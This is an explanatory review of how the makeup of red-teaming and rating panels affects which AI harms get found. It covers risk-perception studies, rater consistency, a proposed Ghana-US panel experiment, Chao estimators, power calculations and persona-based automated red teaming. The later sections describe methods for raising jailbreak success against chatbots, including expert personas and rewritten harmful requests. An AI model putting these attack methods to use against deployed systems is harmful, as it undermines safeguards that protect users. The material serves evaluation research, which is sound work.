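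Psychologists have studied group differences in judgements of danger for much longer than AI developers have. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) is based on a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans, who rated the health risks of 25 hazards such as nuclear power, smoking and pesticides in food. White men gave lower average ratings than White women for all 25. White and non-White men differed significantly on 20, while non-White men and women differed significantly only on stress. This pattern became known as the "white male effect". Biology does not easily explain it, because a biological difference between men and women should appear in every racial group. The effect also remained when Flynn and colleagues controlled for income and education.

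Flynn and colleagues attributed the effect to 246 White men, about 40% of the White men surveyed, who gave especially low ratings. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than everyone else, and 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of other people. But the researchers formed this subgroup by removing the White men with the lowest ratings until the average for the rest matched everyone else's. That procedure guaranteed the match, so it isn't evidence that only a minority of White men differ from other people. Another 124 people, most of them White women, gave ratings in the subgroup's range.

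Some of the gap may reflect better knowledge. About 45% of White respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, and the share of non-White respondents who agreed was 20.5 percentage points higher. If non-White respondents were right about their neighbourhoods, they had reason to worry more, although the survey asked about risks to the American public as a whole. Feelings of vulnerability also seem to matter. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) reports a survey of 1,192 people in which those who felt vulnerable and thought that minorities suffered an unfair share of pollution rated risks higher. But these attitudes didn't account for all of the differences by race and gender.

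In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed an explanation based on cultural values, in which people tend to dismiss a claimed danger when it threatens activities central to their identity. For example, a man whose standing depends on running a factory has a motive to doubt that factories harm anyone. In their study of 1,800 people, race and gender affected perceptions of risk only in combination with worldview. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the white male effect disappears once researchers account for White men who favour both social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation, a group that makes up less than a sixth of the population.

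The same men can fear other things. In a 2012 Cultural Cognition Project post, Kahan expects them to see high taxes on business as a danger to society. He argues that men seem more tolerant of risk only if the list of risks leaves out what frightens White men. Similarly, a panel may look strict because its members care about the harms the developer chose to list, and a different list might make another panel look stricter.

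Kahan's explanation also makes it hard to separate a rater's values from his ability to notice harm. A rater who dislikes accusations of racism may fail to notice that a letter is condescending, even if he knows the history of the phrase. Kahan and colleagues think that other groups, including egalitarians, also accept or dismiss dangers to suit their values, so a rater on the other side might see condescension where there is none. Giving either rater more facts may not help much.

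The racial part of the white male effect doesn't seem to carry over to attitudes towards AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), women were consistently more worried about AI than men, but White people were no more or less worried than others. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that non-White participants, particularly Black ones, trusted AI more than White participants did. The political pattern may reverse, since *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that conservatives saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. The gender gap isn't universal. Northeastern University (2026) describes a study in which women were more sceptical of AI at work than men only when its economic effects were uncertain.

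Some people may worry more than others in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), based on a survey of 5,255 Americans, found that those who were more concerned about AI also considered driving hazards more serious. In a rating task, people who worry more would probably have a lower threshold for calling a reply harmful. But all of these surveys asked about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how anyone would judge a particular reply.

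### Answers constructed on the spot

Explanations based on values assume that raters have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer:

- Some people have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it.
- Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.
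- Others misunderstand the task or don't read the output carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with the ratings developers use to train models, but they think that red teaming has the same problem.

One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

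Most ratings were steadier than this. Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' scores on three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 70.8% of cases, a rater's two scores were within 15 points, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. With only three pairs, these percentages depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. One pair also seems not quite equivalent, because only one of its prompts included the condition that a security researcher would take an app apart "without exploiting" it.

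More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes panels more lenient. But consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 will be very consistent, so strictness may partly explain the consistency.

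Demographic traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between raters. Unstable answers are therefore unlikely to cause a large, lasting gap between groups, though in a small panel they could easily produce a gap by chance. Misread instructions are harder to detect. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always understands a word differently from everyone else will pass every test of consistency. If members of one group tend to read "harmful" as "dangerous", the gap between groups will be stable but won't reflect a difference in which harms they noticed.

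### Disagreement without a right answer

Some disagreements will remain even when everyone knows the facts and understands the question, but they can still be informative. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* argues that it is often unrealistic to expect a single true answer, and that it matters more for each rater to interpret the questions consistently than for all of them to agree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that even a constructed preference can be useful. Someone who prefers one reply to another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably take into account.

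Suppose 60% of Black professionals find "remarkably articulate" insulting, 40% take it as a compliment, and discussion changes nobody's mind. There may be no fact that proves either side right. But the developer has learned that the phrase will insult many of the people it is meant to praise, and can have the model write "an excellent speaker" instead without making the letter worse. A panel that unanimously passed the letter would have given the developer no reason to make the change.

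The developer still needs to know why people disagreed. If the 40% passed the letter only because they thought the question was about physical danger, the developer should reword the question and ask them again before deciding how divided people are.

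## How could the effect be tested properly?

A proper test would let people from different groups search the same system freely, then compare what mixed and uniform panels found. None of the studies described so far did this. Some had no outsiders doing the same work for comparison, and others, like STAR, told every tester what kind of harm to look for. The test could borrow methods from ecology, software testing and usability research, but it would need more people than most red-teaming projects recruit.

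Suppose a developer wants to know whether panels that mix Ghanaians and Americans find harms that all-Ghanaian and all-American panels miss. The experiment could go like this:

1. Recruit 120 people in Ghana and 120 in the United States, all fluent in English.
2. Give everyone a warm-up task on a different model and use the scores to match the two groups on skill. For every American who finds eight faults, include a Ghanaian who finds about eight.
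3. Assign people at random to panels of six: ten all-Ghanaian panels, ten all-American ones, and twenty with three people from each country.
4. Give everyone the same model, training, time and instructions. The instructions ask for anything the model does that could harm or wrong someone, without naming a group or a type of harm.
5. Have testers report each harm separately and explain what is wrong with it.
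6. Remove names and nationalities from the reports, shuffle them, and have coders merge reports of the same harm without knowing who wrote them.

The experiment needs both all-American and all-Ghanaian panels to compare with the mixed ones. If all the uniform panels were American and the Ghanaians happened to be better testers, the mixed panels would do better for that reason alone.

Evaluators need to be matched on skill even if the test includes both kinds of uniform panel. Suppose every American finds any given harm with probability 0.1 and every Ghanaian finds it with probability 0.3, whatever the harm is. An all-American panel then finds 47% of the harms, an all-Ghanaian panel 88% and a mixed panel 75%. The mixed panel finds more than the average uniform panel (68%), even though neither group is worse at finding some harms than others. The developer should therefore also check whether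 mixed panels find more harms than the better kind of uniform panel.

The warm-up should measure only general skill at making a model misbehave, because matching people on how much they know about Ghanaian customs would remove the difference the developer wants to study.

Two groups keep the arithmetic simple, but a real study should include several. Comparing only Ghanaians and Americans would provide little evidence about the effects of age or disability.

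### Why two panels always differ

Usability researchers, who study how easy products are to use, have known since the 1990s that different evaluators report different problems, which they call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they detected, only 20% were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by just one.

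Overlap between two evaluators is usually measured by any-two agreement, the number of problems both listed divided by the number listed by at least one. If two people list ten problems each and share four, their agreement is 4/16, or 25%. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 such figures from earlier research, which ranged from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. The lowest came from four teams that examined the same calendar program. Together they reported 162 problems, only one of which appeared on all four lists.

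Agreement was higher when evaluators watched the same people using the product. Sauro gives a median of 59% for these studies, but the ten figures he marks as controlled this way have a median of about 50%. The other 23 have a median of 17%, which is also the figure MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives for studies with few controls. Agreement among red teamers is probably closer to 17%, since each of them elicits different outputs.

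Even experienced evaluators differ in which problems they find. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found such differences among both novices and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals analysed the same moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems the group reported in total.

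A developer who compares one mixed panel with one uniform panel will almost certainly find that each found harms the other missed, even if diversity has no effect. A second all-American panel might have found just as many harms that the first one missed. To learn anything about diversity, the developer has to know how much panels of the same kind differ from one another, which is why the experiment has twenty panels of each kind.

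### Counting panels instead of people

The panel is the unit of analysis because the claim is about its members' pooled findings, and individual scores don't show how much one member's findings overlap with another's.

People who work together also influence each other. If one member of a six-person panel suggests asking the model about religion and the other five follow, six lists of religious harms come from one idea. Treating the six as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. An experiment with 240 people in 40 panels whose members talk to each other therefore has 40 independent observations.

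A mixed panel might do better because its members know different things, or because they behave differently in mixed company, as the White jurors in Sommers' experiment did. To separate these explanations, the developer could divide the work into two stages. In the first, everyone searches alone for two hours without knowing who else is on the panel. In the second, half of the panels of each kind meet and search together for an hour, while members of the other panels keep searching alone.

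Suppose that after the first stage, the pooled lists of mixed panels average 40 harms and those of uniform panels average 34. Panel members haven't talked to each other yet, so the difference of six must come from what they found separately. Suppose also that an extra hour of working alone adds four harms to either kind of panel's list, while an hour of working together adds nine for a mixed panel and five for a uniform one. Discussion therefore adds five harms for a mixed panel and one for a uniform panel. Without the panels that continued working alone, the developer couldn't tell how much of the increase came from discussion rather than the extra hour.

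When people work alone, a computer can also combine their lists into many simulated panels and average the results, so the findings depend less on who happened to be grouped together. But these panels share members, so even a thousand of them contain evidence from only 240 people.

### What to count

The main outcome is the number of distinct harms on a panel's pooled list, which depends heavily on how coders merge the reports. One coder might count a cat's eye and a monitor lizard in a house as a single harm, bad omens, while another might count two. Sauro found that only one of the studies he reviewed explained how its researchers decided that two descriptions referred to the same problem. The developer should write the merging rules before anyone sees the reports, have two coders apply them separately, and publish how often they agreed. The coders should come from both countries, because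 someone who knows nothing about Ghanaian beliefs may merge harms that a Ghanaian would keep separate. Even with nationalities removed from the reports, coders will sometimes be able to guess them, since a report about an Ewe proverb was probably written by a Ghanaian.

Counting the harms that only one group found is also useful, but chance produces many of these. Suppose a panel of three Ghanaians and three Americans finds 40 harms. Only one tester found 12 of them, exactly two testers found 6, and three or more found the other 22. The 12 harms found by a single tester were necessarily found by only one group. If nationality made no difference, the two testers who found the same harm would still come from the same country 40% of the time, which adds two or three more. So about 14 harms found by only one group would not be evidence of a blind spot.

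The developer should show the harms that only Ghanaian testers found to Americans who haven't taken part, and the harms that only American testers found to new Ghanaians. If the Americans agree that an output is harmful after reading an explanation, the American testers probably overlooked it. If they understand the explanation but don't think the output is harmful, the two groups judge harm differently, and American testers wouldn't have reported it even after a longer search. The developer should also include some harmless outputs to identify people who agree with everything.

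Severity matters because a panel that finds 20 serious harms may be more useful than one that finds 30 trivial ones. New raters from both countries should score the severity of each harm, since testers may exaggerate the importance of what they found. The developer can then compare the number of serious harms on each list as well as the total.

A panel could produce a long list of harms by reporting everything, so the developer also has to count false alarms, as in signal detection. A report might count as false if nobody can get the model to repeat the behaviour, or if most judges from each country reject the tester's explanation. A simple majority of all the judges would favour whichever country supplied more of them.

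### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test, which Prabhakaran and colleagues used on raters, can show whether chance explains a mixed panel's advantage. The developer keeps each tester's list of harms unchanged, shuffles the labels "Ghanaian" and "American" among the testers, and recalculates the advantage.

For example, suppose Ama and Kofi are Ghanaian and Carol and Dan are American. Ama finds harms 1, 2 and 3, and Kofi finds harms 1, 2 and 4. Carol finds harms 5, 6 and 7, and Dan finds harms 5, 6 and 8. Each same-country pair finds four harms in total and any mixed pair finds six, so mixing adds two.

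There are only three ways to divide four people into two pairs. If Ama shared a label with Carol, and Kofi with Dan, the "uniform" pairs would find six harms each and the "mixed" pairs would average five, so mixing would appear to reduce the number of harms found by one. The remaining division gives the same result. The real labels give the largest gain of the three, but a random division would produce that gain one time in three, so the p-value is 0.33.

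With four people from each country, there are 35 ways to divide the eight people into two equal groups, so the p-value could be as low as 1/35, or about 0.03. With 120 from each, a computer can try 10,000 random divisions. If only 80 of them give a gain at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.008. The same random divisions show how many harms only one group would be expected to find by chance.

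The way labels are shuffled must match the experiment's design. If testers from different countries still differ a little in skill, the computer should swap country labels only between people with similar warm-up scores. If testers worked in panels, it should swap the labels "mixed" and "uniform" between whole panels, because nobody can know what a person would have found working with different people.

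Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, use a similar idea to compare AI models. They randomly mix two models' data to see how large a difference chance would produce, then compare that with the difference in the unmixed data.

### Estimating the harms nobody found

Developers can't calculate coverage directly, because nobody knows how many harms a system has. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, explain a method called Chao1, which uses the rarest finds to estimate how many species remain undetected:

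estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

For a panel, S is the number of harms it found, f₁ is the number that only one tester found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. The panel that found 40 harms, 12 of them by one tester and 6 by two, has an estimated total of

40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 12 = 52

By this estimate, the panel found 77% of the harms. The reasoning is that if testers keep finding harms that nobody else found, there are probably more that nobody has found yet. If each harm the panel found had been found by at least two testers, the estimate would be 100%.

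Strictly, Chao1 is for counts of individual animals. Chao2 is for counts of how many traps or testers detected something, and it multiplies the added term by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of testers. With six testers, it gives 50 instead of 52. The uncertainty is much larger than this correction. A formula in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives a 95% interval of about 43 to 85 for the simpler estimate of 52.

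Finding the remaining harms could also take a lot of work. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 18 forest plots in New York that found 33 species of ants. Eight occurred in only one plot and five in exactly two, so the estimated total was 39, but finding them all would have taken another 62 plots. By the same method, about four more testers would bring the panel's list to 45 harms, but finding all 50 would take about 30 more.

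The estimate is very sensitive to the coders' decisions. Suppose that, for three of the six harms that two testers found, the coders mistake the two reports for different harms. The panel then appears to have found 43 harms, 18 of them by one tester and three by two, and the estimated total rises from 52 to 97.

More fundamentally, Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the total number of harms. It works best when the undetected harms are about as hard to find as those found once. If every member of a uniform panel has almost no chance of noticing a certain kind of harm, those harms won't be counted in f₁ or f₂. The panel could find every other harm several times and get an estimate of nearly 100% coverage. A developer therefore can't use the method to show that a uniform panel isn't missing whole kinds of harm.

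Chao and Colwell warn against comparing such lower bounds between places when rare species vary a lot in how easy they are to detect. They recommend comparing samples of equal size or equal completeness instead. For panels, this means comparing how many harms mixed and uniform panels found with the same number of testers, and using the estimate only as a rough guide to how many harms all the panels together have missed.

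Software engineers have already borrowed these methods. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats faults and other program behaviours as species, and the inputs of an automatic testing program as the sample. Böhme tried the estimators on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of testing. He found reasonably little bias, even though the testing program used its earlier discoveries to choose what to try next, as human red teamers do. But an automatic tester can try millions of inputs, far more than a panel of six can, so the estimators may do worse with people.

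### How many people does it take?

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The calculation is simplest for raters. Suppose in-group raters flag 45% of harmful outputs and out-group raters 39%, a gap about as large as the one in STAR's tables. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group must supply

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.61) / (0.45 − 0.39)² ≈ 1,060 ratings

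The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the significance level and the power.

This assumes that the ratings are independent, but one person usually gives many, and a strict rater is strict throughout. If each rater gives m ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply the sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that give in to users' false medical claims, uses the same formula for items that share a medical question. With 30 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Each group then needs about 4,100 ratings, or nearly 140 raters, compared with 35 if the developer ignored the correlation.

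Asking each person for more ratings hardly helps. Thirty ratings from one rater are worth about eight independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only ten. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports a simulation with the same pattern, in which statistical power dropped sharply when a fixed number of judgements came from only a few people.

Pandita and colleagues compared AI models using a dataset of social media comments in which the same people rated whole batches. Accounting for these repeated ratings raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500, depending on how they compared the models. Repeated ratings cause the same problem when comparing groups of raters.

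Many existing studies are too small to test the effect reliably. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design in language research, three workers rating 100 items, usually has too little statistical power. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggests that as many as 100 raters per item could help detect small differences. A small study that finds no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

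An experiment on discovery needs a separate calculation, because its observations are panels. If the standard deviation between panels of the same kind is s harms and the developer wants to detect a gain of d, each side needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² panels

If s is 8, twenty panels on each side are enough to detect a gain of about seven harms. To detect a gain of three, the developer would need about 110 panels on each side, or more than 1,300 people. Nobody knows s for red teams, so the developer should first run a small pilot to estimate it.

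### Expertise, language, effort and pay

Random assignment makes mixed and uniform panels comparable on average, but researchers can't randomly assign nationality, so the Ghanaian and American recruits may differ in other ways. If mixed panels do better, those differences could be the cause. For example, if the Ghanaians are students and the Americans are retired teachers, the experiment compares ages and occupations as much as nationalities.

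Language is the hardest of these differences to deal with. Rastogi and colleagues found that the types of harm in their student red teamers' submissions varied with the language of the prompt. Religion, for instance, came up more often in Arabic, Hausa and Kannada than in other languages. If the Ghanaians in the experiment used Twi and the Americans used English, the developer couldn't tell whether differences in the harms they found came from the testers or the languages. If everyone worked in English, the developer would avoid this problem but miss any harm that appears only in Twi. A second experiment could compare Ghanaians with foreigners who speak Twi well, though it would be hard to find enough such foreigners.

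Whether to control for a difference between evaluators, such as language, depends on what the test is for. A company deciding whether to hire testers in Accra will get their languages along with everything else they know, so it has no reason to remove the effect of language from the comparison. But a researcher who wants to know whether nationality matters apart from language needs to control for it.

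Effort is easier to control. Everyone should have the same amount of time, and the developer should compare panels after the same number of prompts too, since a fast typist can try twice as many ideas in an hour. Pay is harder to set because $15 an hour is worth much more in Accra than in Boston. Whether pay is equal in dollars or relative to local wages, it could affect how hard people work. The developer could offer two rates in each country, assign them at random, and check whether the better-paid testers find more harms. Payment shouldn't depend on whether other people agree with a report, as points did in Adversarial Nibbler.

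### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some told people only to make the model behave badly, while others named a single risk. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. If two projects with different testers report different harms, any of these differences could be the reason.

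Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which an AI model replaced the human testers. They started from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers, including those from Anthropic's early project. They rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, including itself. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, which another AI model judged.

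The attacker and its method never changed, but the success rate did:

| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Included examples | 21.7% |
| Had no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined harm | 15.1% |
| Didn't define harm | 18.7% |

Short and long instructions also worked better than medium-length ones. Choosing a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a different target model. In the rating example, the odds at 45% are 1.28 times the odds at 39%. If people responded to instructions as the model did, a difference in wording between two panels' instructions could produce an effect as large as the one the developer was looking for.

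The result for the kind of harm is more reliable than the results for examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues chose the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Instructions with examples may have worked better because of something else about those originals, and running thousands of attacks doesn't solve this when there are only five originals. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a simulation can't replace research with people. The success rate also doesn't measure how many different harms are found, because eliciting the same harm twenty times raises it more than eliciting ten different harms once each.

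Even so, the study is a good reason to give every panel the same written instructions and to publish them. Panels may still interpret the instructions differently, since people in different countries can understand "harmful" differently. Before testing begins, testers could explain the task in their own words, and the developer could reword anything that one group tends to misread.

### Planted faults

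A developer could deliberately put harms into the model instead of estimating how many it has. Software engineers similarly make slightly altered versions of a program, called mutants, and check whether their tests detect the changes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each mutant as a species and uses a Chao estimate to predict how many mutants testing could eventually detect.

A developer might train a private copy of a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, or to make a particular ethnic joke, whenever a certain subject comes up. If the developer plants 20 such faults and a panel finds 15, the panel has found 75% of them. If the panel also finds 30 harms that nobody planted, and these are about as easy to find as the planted ones, the model probably had about 40 unplanted harms in total. The developer could also check how well the Chao estimate predicts the known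 total of 20 planted faults.

Planting faults can't show whether mixed panels find more harms in real systems, because the result depends on which faults the developer plants. A mixed panel with Ghanaian members will almost certainly do well if half the faults require knowledge of Ghana, but those members will have no special advantage if none do. The test also leaves out any harm the developer didn't think of. Planting faults is more useful for finding out how large a difference in knowledge has to be before it affects what a panel finds.

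### Incident records

Records of harm that has already happened don't depend on what a developer thinks to plant. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used such records to see what experts overlook. They collected the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They compared these with 967 risks that researchers had named and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports. Each figure below is a share of all the risks or incidents in that source:

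| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have blind spots about malicious use and misinformation. This supports the idea that people in different jobs notice different risks, but they didn't compare demographic groups. The figures also measure emphasis, so developers could have mentioned every important kind of fraud and still have a low percentage because they wrote so much about bias. In addition, 96% of the risk sections in the documentation were exact duplicates, and the comparison included the copies. The 4% may therefore partly reflect what a few widely copied documents happened to mention.

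News reports are also an imperfect standard. As Rao and colleagues point out, slow social harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news, so researchers may be right to worry about them more than incident records alone would justify. Journalists probably also miss some harms to people they rarely write about. A harm that a Ghanaian tester found but no newspaper reported would look like a false alarm.

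The developer could have each panel test an older model whose incidents are already on record, using people who haven't heard of them, and check which incidents each panel predicted. This would be better than sealing the panels' lists before a new model's release and checking them against incidents a year later. A responsible developer would fix the serious harms on the lists, so those harms would never appear in the records and the best predictions would be counted as mistakes. Testing an older model would still favour the panel that best predicted what journalists report, but the incidents would be real and the testers wouldn't have chosen them.

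## Can AI personas stand in for diverse testers?

Recruiting 240 people for one experiment is expensive, and so is assembling a diverse panel for every new model. Researchers have therefore tried replacing some of the people with personas. In persona prompting, they give a language model a description of a person, such as a Black woman in her twenties, and tell it to answer as that person would. The model can then write test prompts as a red teamer would, or rate outputs. As with people, doing one of these jobs well is weak evidence of being able to do the other.

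A model using personas can produce as many ratings as human testers for far less money, and the personas can describe people whom a developer would struggle to recruit. Rastogi and colleagues paid each of DIVE's raters $22.50, so the 637 people in their main analysis cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 pictures. Using a model also spares people the kind of distress that Kim and colleagues' participants felt after provoking a chatbot to insult them.

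### Personas that write test prompts

PersonaTeaming, a method from researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, adds personas to an automated red-teaming program called RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus takes harmful requests from a public collection and has a language model rewrite them to fit various risk categories and attack styles. PersonaTeaming also tells the model to rewrite them as a particular person would.

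Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote four personas by hand for *Persona Teaming*. Two were experts, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, described by their professional background and behaviour. The other two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, whose descriptions put more weight on attributes such as ethnicity, religion and wealth. The program can also invent a persona to suit each request. The language model that rewrites the requests also scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the request, and the program keeps the higher-scoring one.

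The 2025 experiment tested attacks only on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on six models, including GPT-4o. In the table, success is the share of prompts that produced an unsafe reply, and variety is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, 2025 | Variety, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
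| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Expert personas clearly raised the success rate, and the invented ones did so without making the prompts more alike. The two handwritten user personas did slightly better than no persona in 2025 and slightly worse in 2026. Much of the success also came from RainbowPlus's own instructions. Without them, the invented user personas succeeded only 8% of the time in the 2025 experiment.

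Deng and colleagues suggest that demographic details and daily circumstances mainly add variety, while goals and motives make attacks succeed. That is plausible, but the expert and user personas differed in both respects. To find out what ethnicity contributes, the researchers would have to change only the ethnicity in a persona's description.

Higher variety doesn't mean the personas found more kinds of harm. If a farmer persona and a banker persona ask for the same forbidden thing in different words, the variety score goes up, but a developer learns of only one harm. The experiment also started from requests that somebody had already recognised as harmful, so it has the same limitation as STAR, which told its red teamers what to look for.

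There is also no evidence that the personas found what real people with those backgrounds would find. Deng and colleagues compared their method with another program, not with real mothers or yoga instructors. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and judged the replies. If it doesn't associate cats with witchcraft, the prompts it writes for a Nigerian persona probably won't mention the subject, and it won't flag a problem if the subject comes up by accident.

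Deng and colleagues propose a use for personas that doesn't require them to be as authentic. A developer can send a model the same request in the styles of a rural retiree, a non-native English speaker and a parent, and check whether it responds equally safely to all three. If it refuses one and helps another, the model has a flaw, even if real retirees don't write quite like that.

### A tool for human red teamers

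Deng and colleagues also built a tool in which people write their own personas and edit the prompts it generates from them. They tried it with 11 practitioners who evaluate and red team AI systems. All 11 were surprised by prompts from their own personas and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Ten wrote at least one persona about themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push for harmful content when the persona represented them than when it was an invented character.

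Participants mostly succeeded after further work by hand. Those who edited more of the persona's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), though they presumably also made more attempts. Those who wrote more personas had fewer successful attacks (−0.68). Both correlations are very uncertain because there were only 11 participants. Everyone used the persona tool last, after about 20 minutes of practice with other methods, so the study can't separate the benefit of personas from the benefit of practice.

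One participant said most of the prompts sounded like descriptions of a group by outsiders rather than by its members. Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red teamers, though two saw it as a cheap alternative when none are available. The study gives developers a reason to try using personas to give human testers ideas.

### Personas that rate outputs

Ratings are easier to check, because researchers can compare a persona's scores with those of real people from the same group. Rastogi and colleagues did this with DIVE's pictures and a small version of Google's Gemma model. The correlation between the model's scores and people's was about 0.02 without demographic information and about 0.23 when the prompt gave a gender, generation and ethnicity. Adding examples of human ratings didn't raise the correlation further.

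The measure, Kendall's tau, compares how two raters rank pairs of pictures. Ignoring ties, 0.23 means the model put about 62% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Rastogi and colleagues call this low. A human benchmark would make the figure easier to interpret, since DIVE's raters often disagreed with members of their own group too.

It is also unclear whether the model drew on anything specific to each group. The correlation rose by a similar amount for every group, to between 0.22 and 0.25, so the longer prompt may just have made the model better at the task. Rastogi and colleagues could check this by comparing the "Black woman" scores with White men's ratings. If the scores matched those ratings as well as they matched Black women's, the persona would not have captured what distinguishes Black women's ratings.

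In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 openly available models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without personas. Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Personas improved the match for nearly all the models that had not had instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In models that had this training, personas slightly improved the match with White raters and men but worsened it with women and with Black and Asian raters.

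The match with human raters fell most for offensiveness. A Black persona reduced the match with Black raters as much as moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction on the five-point scale. For Black women, the equivalent was about 35%. The next table shows how each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall average, and how far the group's persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

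| Group | Real difference | Change due to persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone did, but the models treated women as far more easily offended. The Black persona moved ratings in the right direction but too far. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. Each comment had only about eight human ratings, so the comparison is unreliable for any single comment but steadier when averaged over 1,500 comments.

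Larger models matched people better overall, but model size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much personas helped. Using larger models may therefore not make personas more helpful, although the largest model in this study was much smaller than today's leading ones.

More detailed personas may not help either. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of up to eight attributes on five models rating toxic comments. Four of the models agreed with people most when the persona had between one and three attributes, and none did best with all eight. But there are 92 ways to choose one to three attributes and only one way to choose all eight, so the best short description would probably beat the full one even if length made no difference. When rating politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona.

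### Individuals and averages

Demographic personas poorly predict what a particular person will say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a model can appear accurate just by predicting the average answer to each question. They subtracted those averages from survey answers and measured how much of the remaining variation between people the model's predictions explained. They explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. More recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

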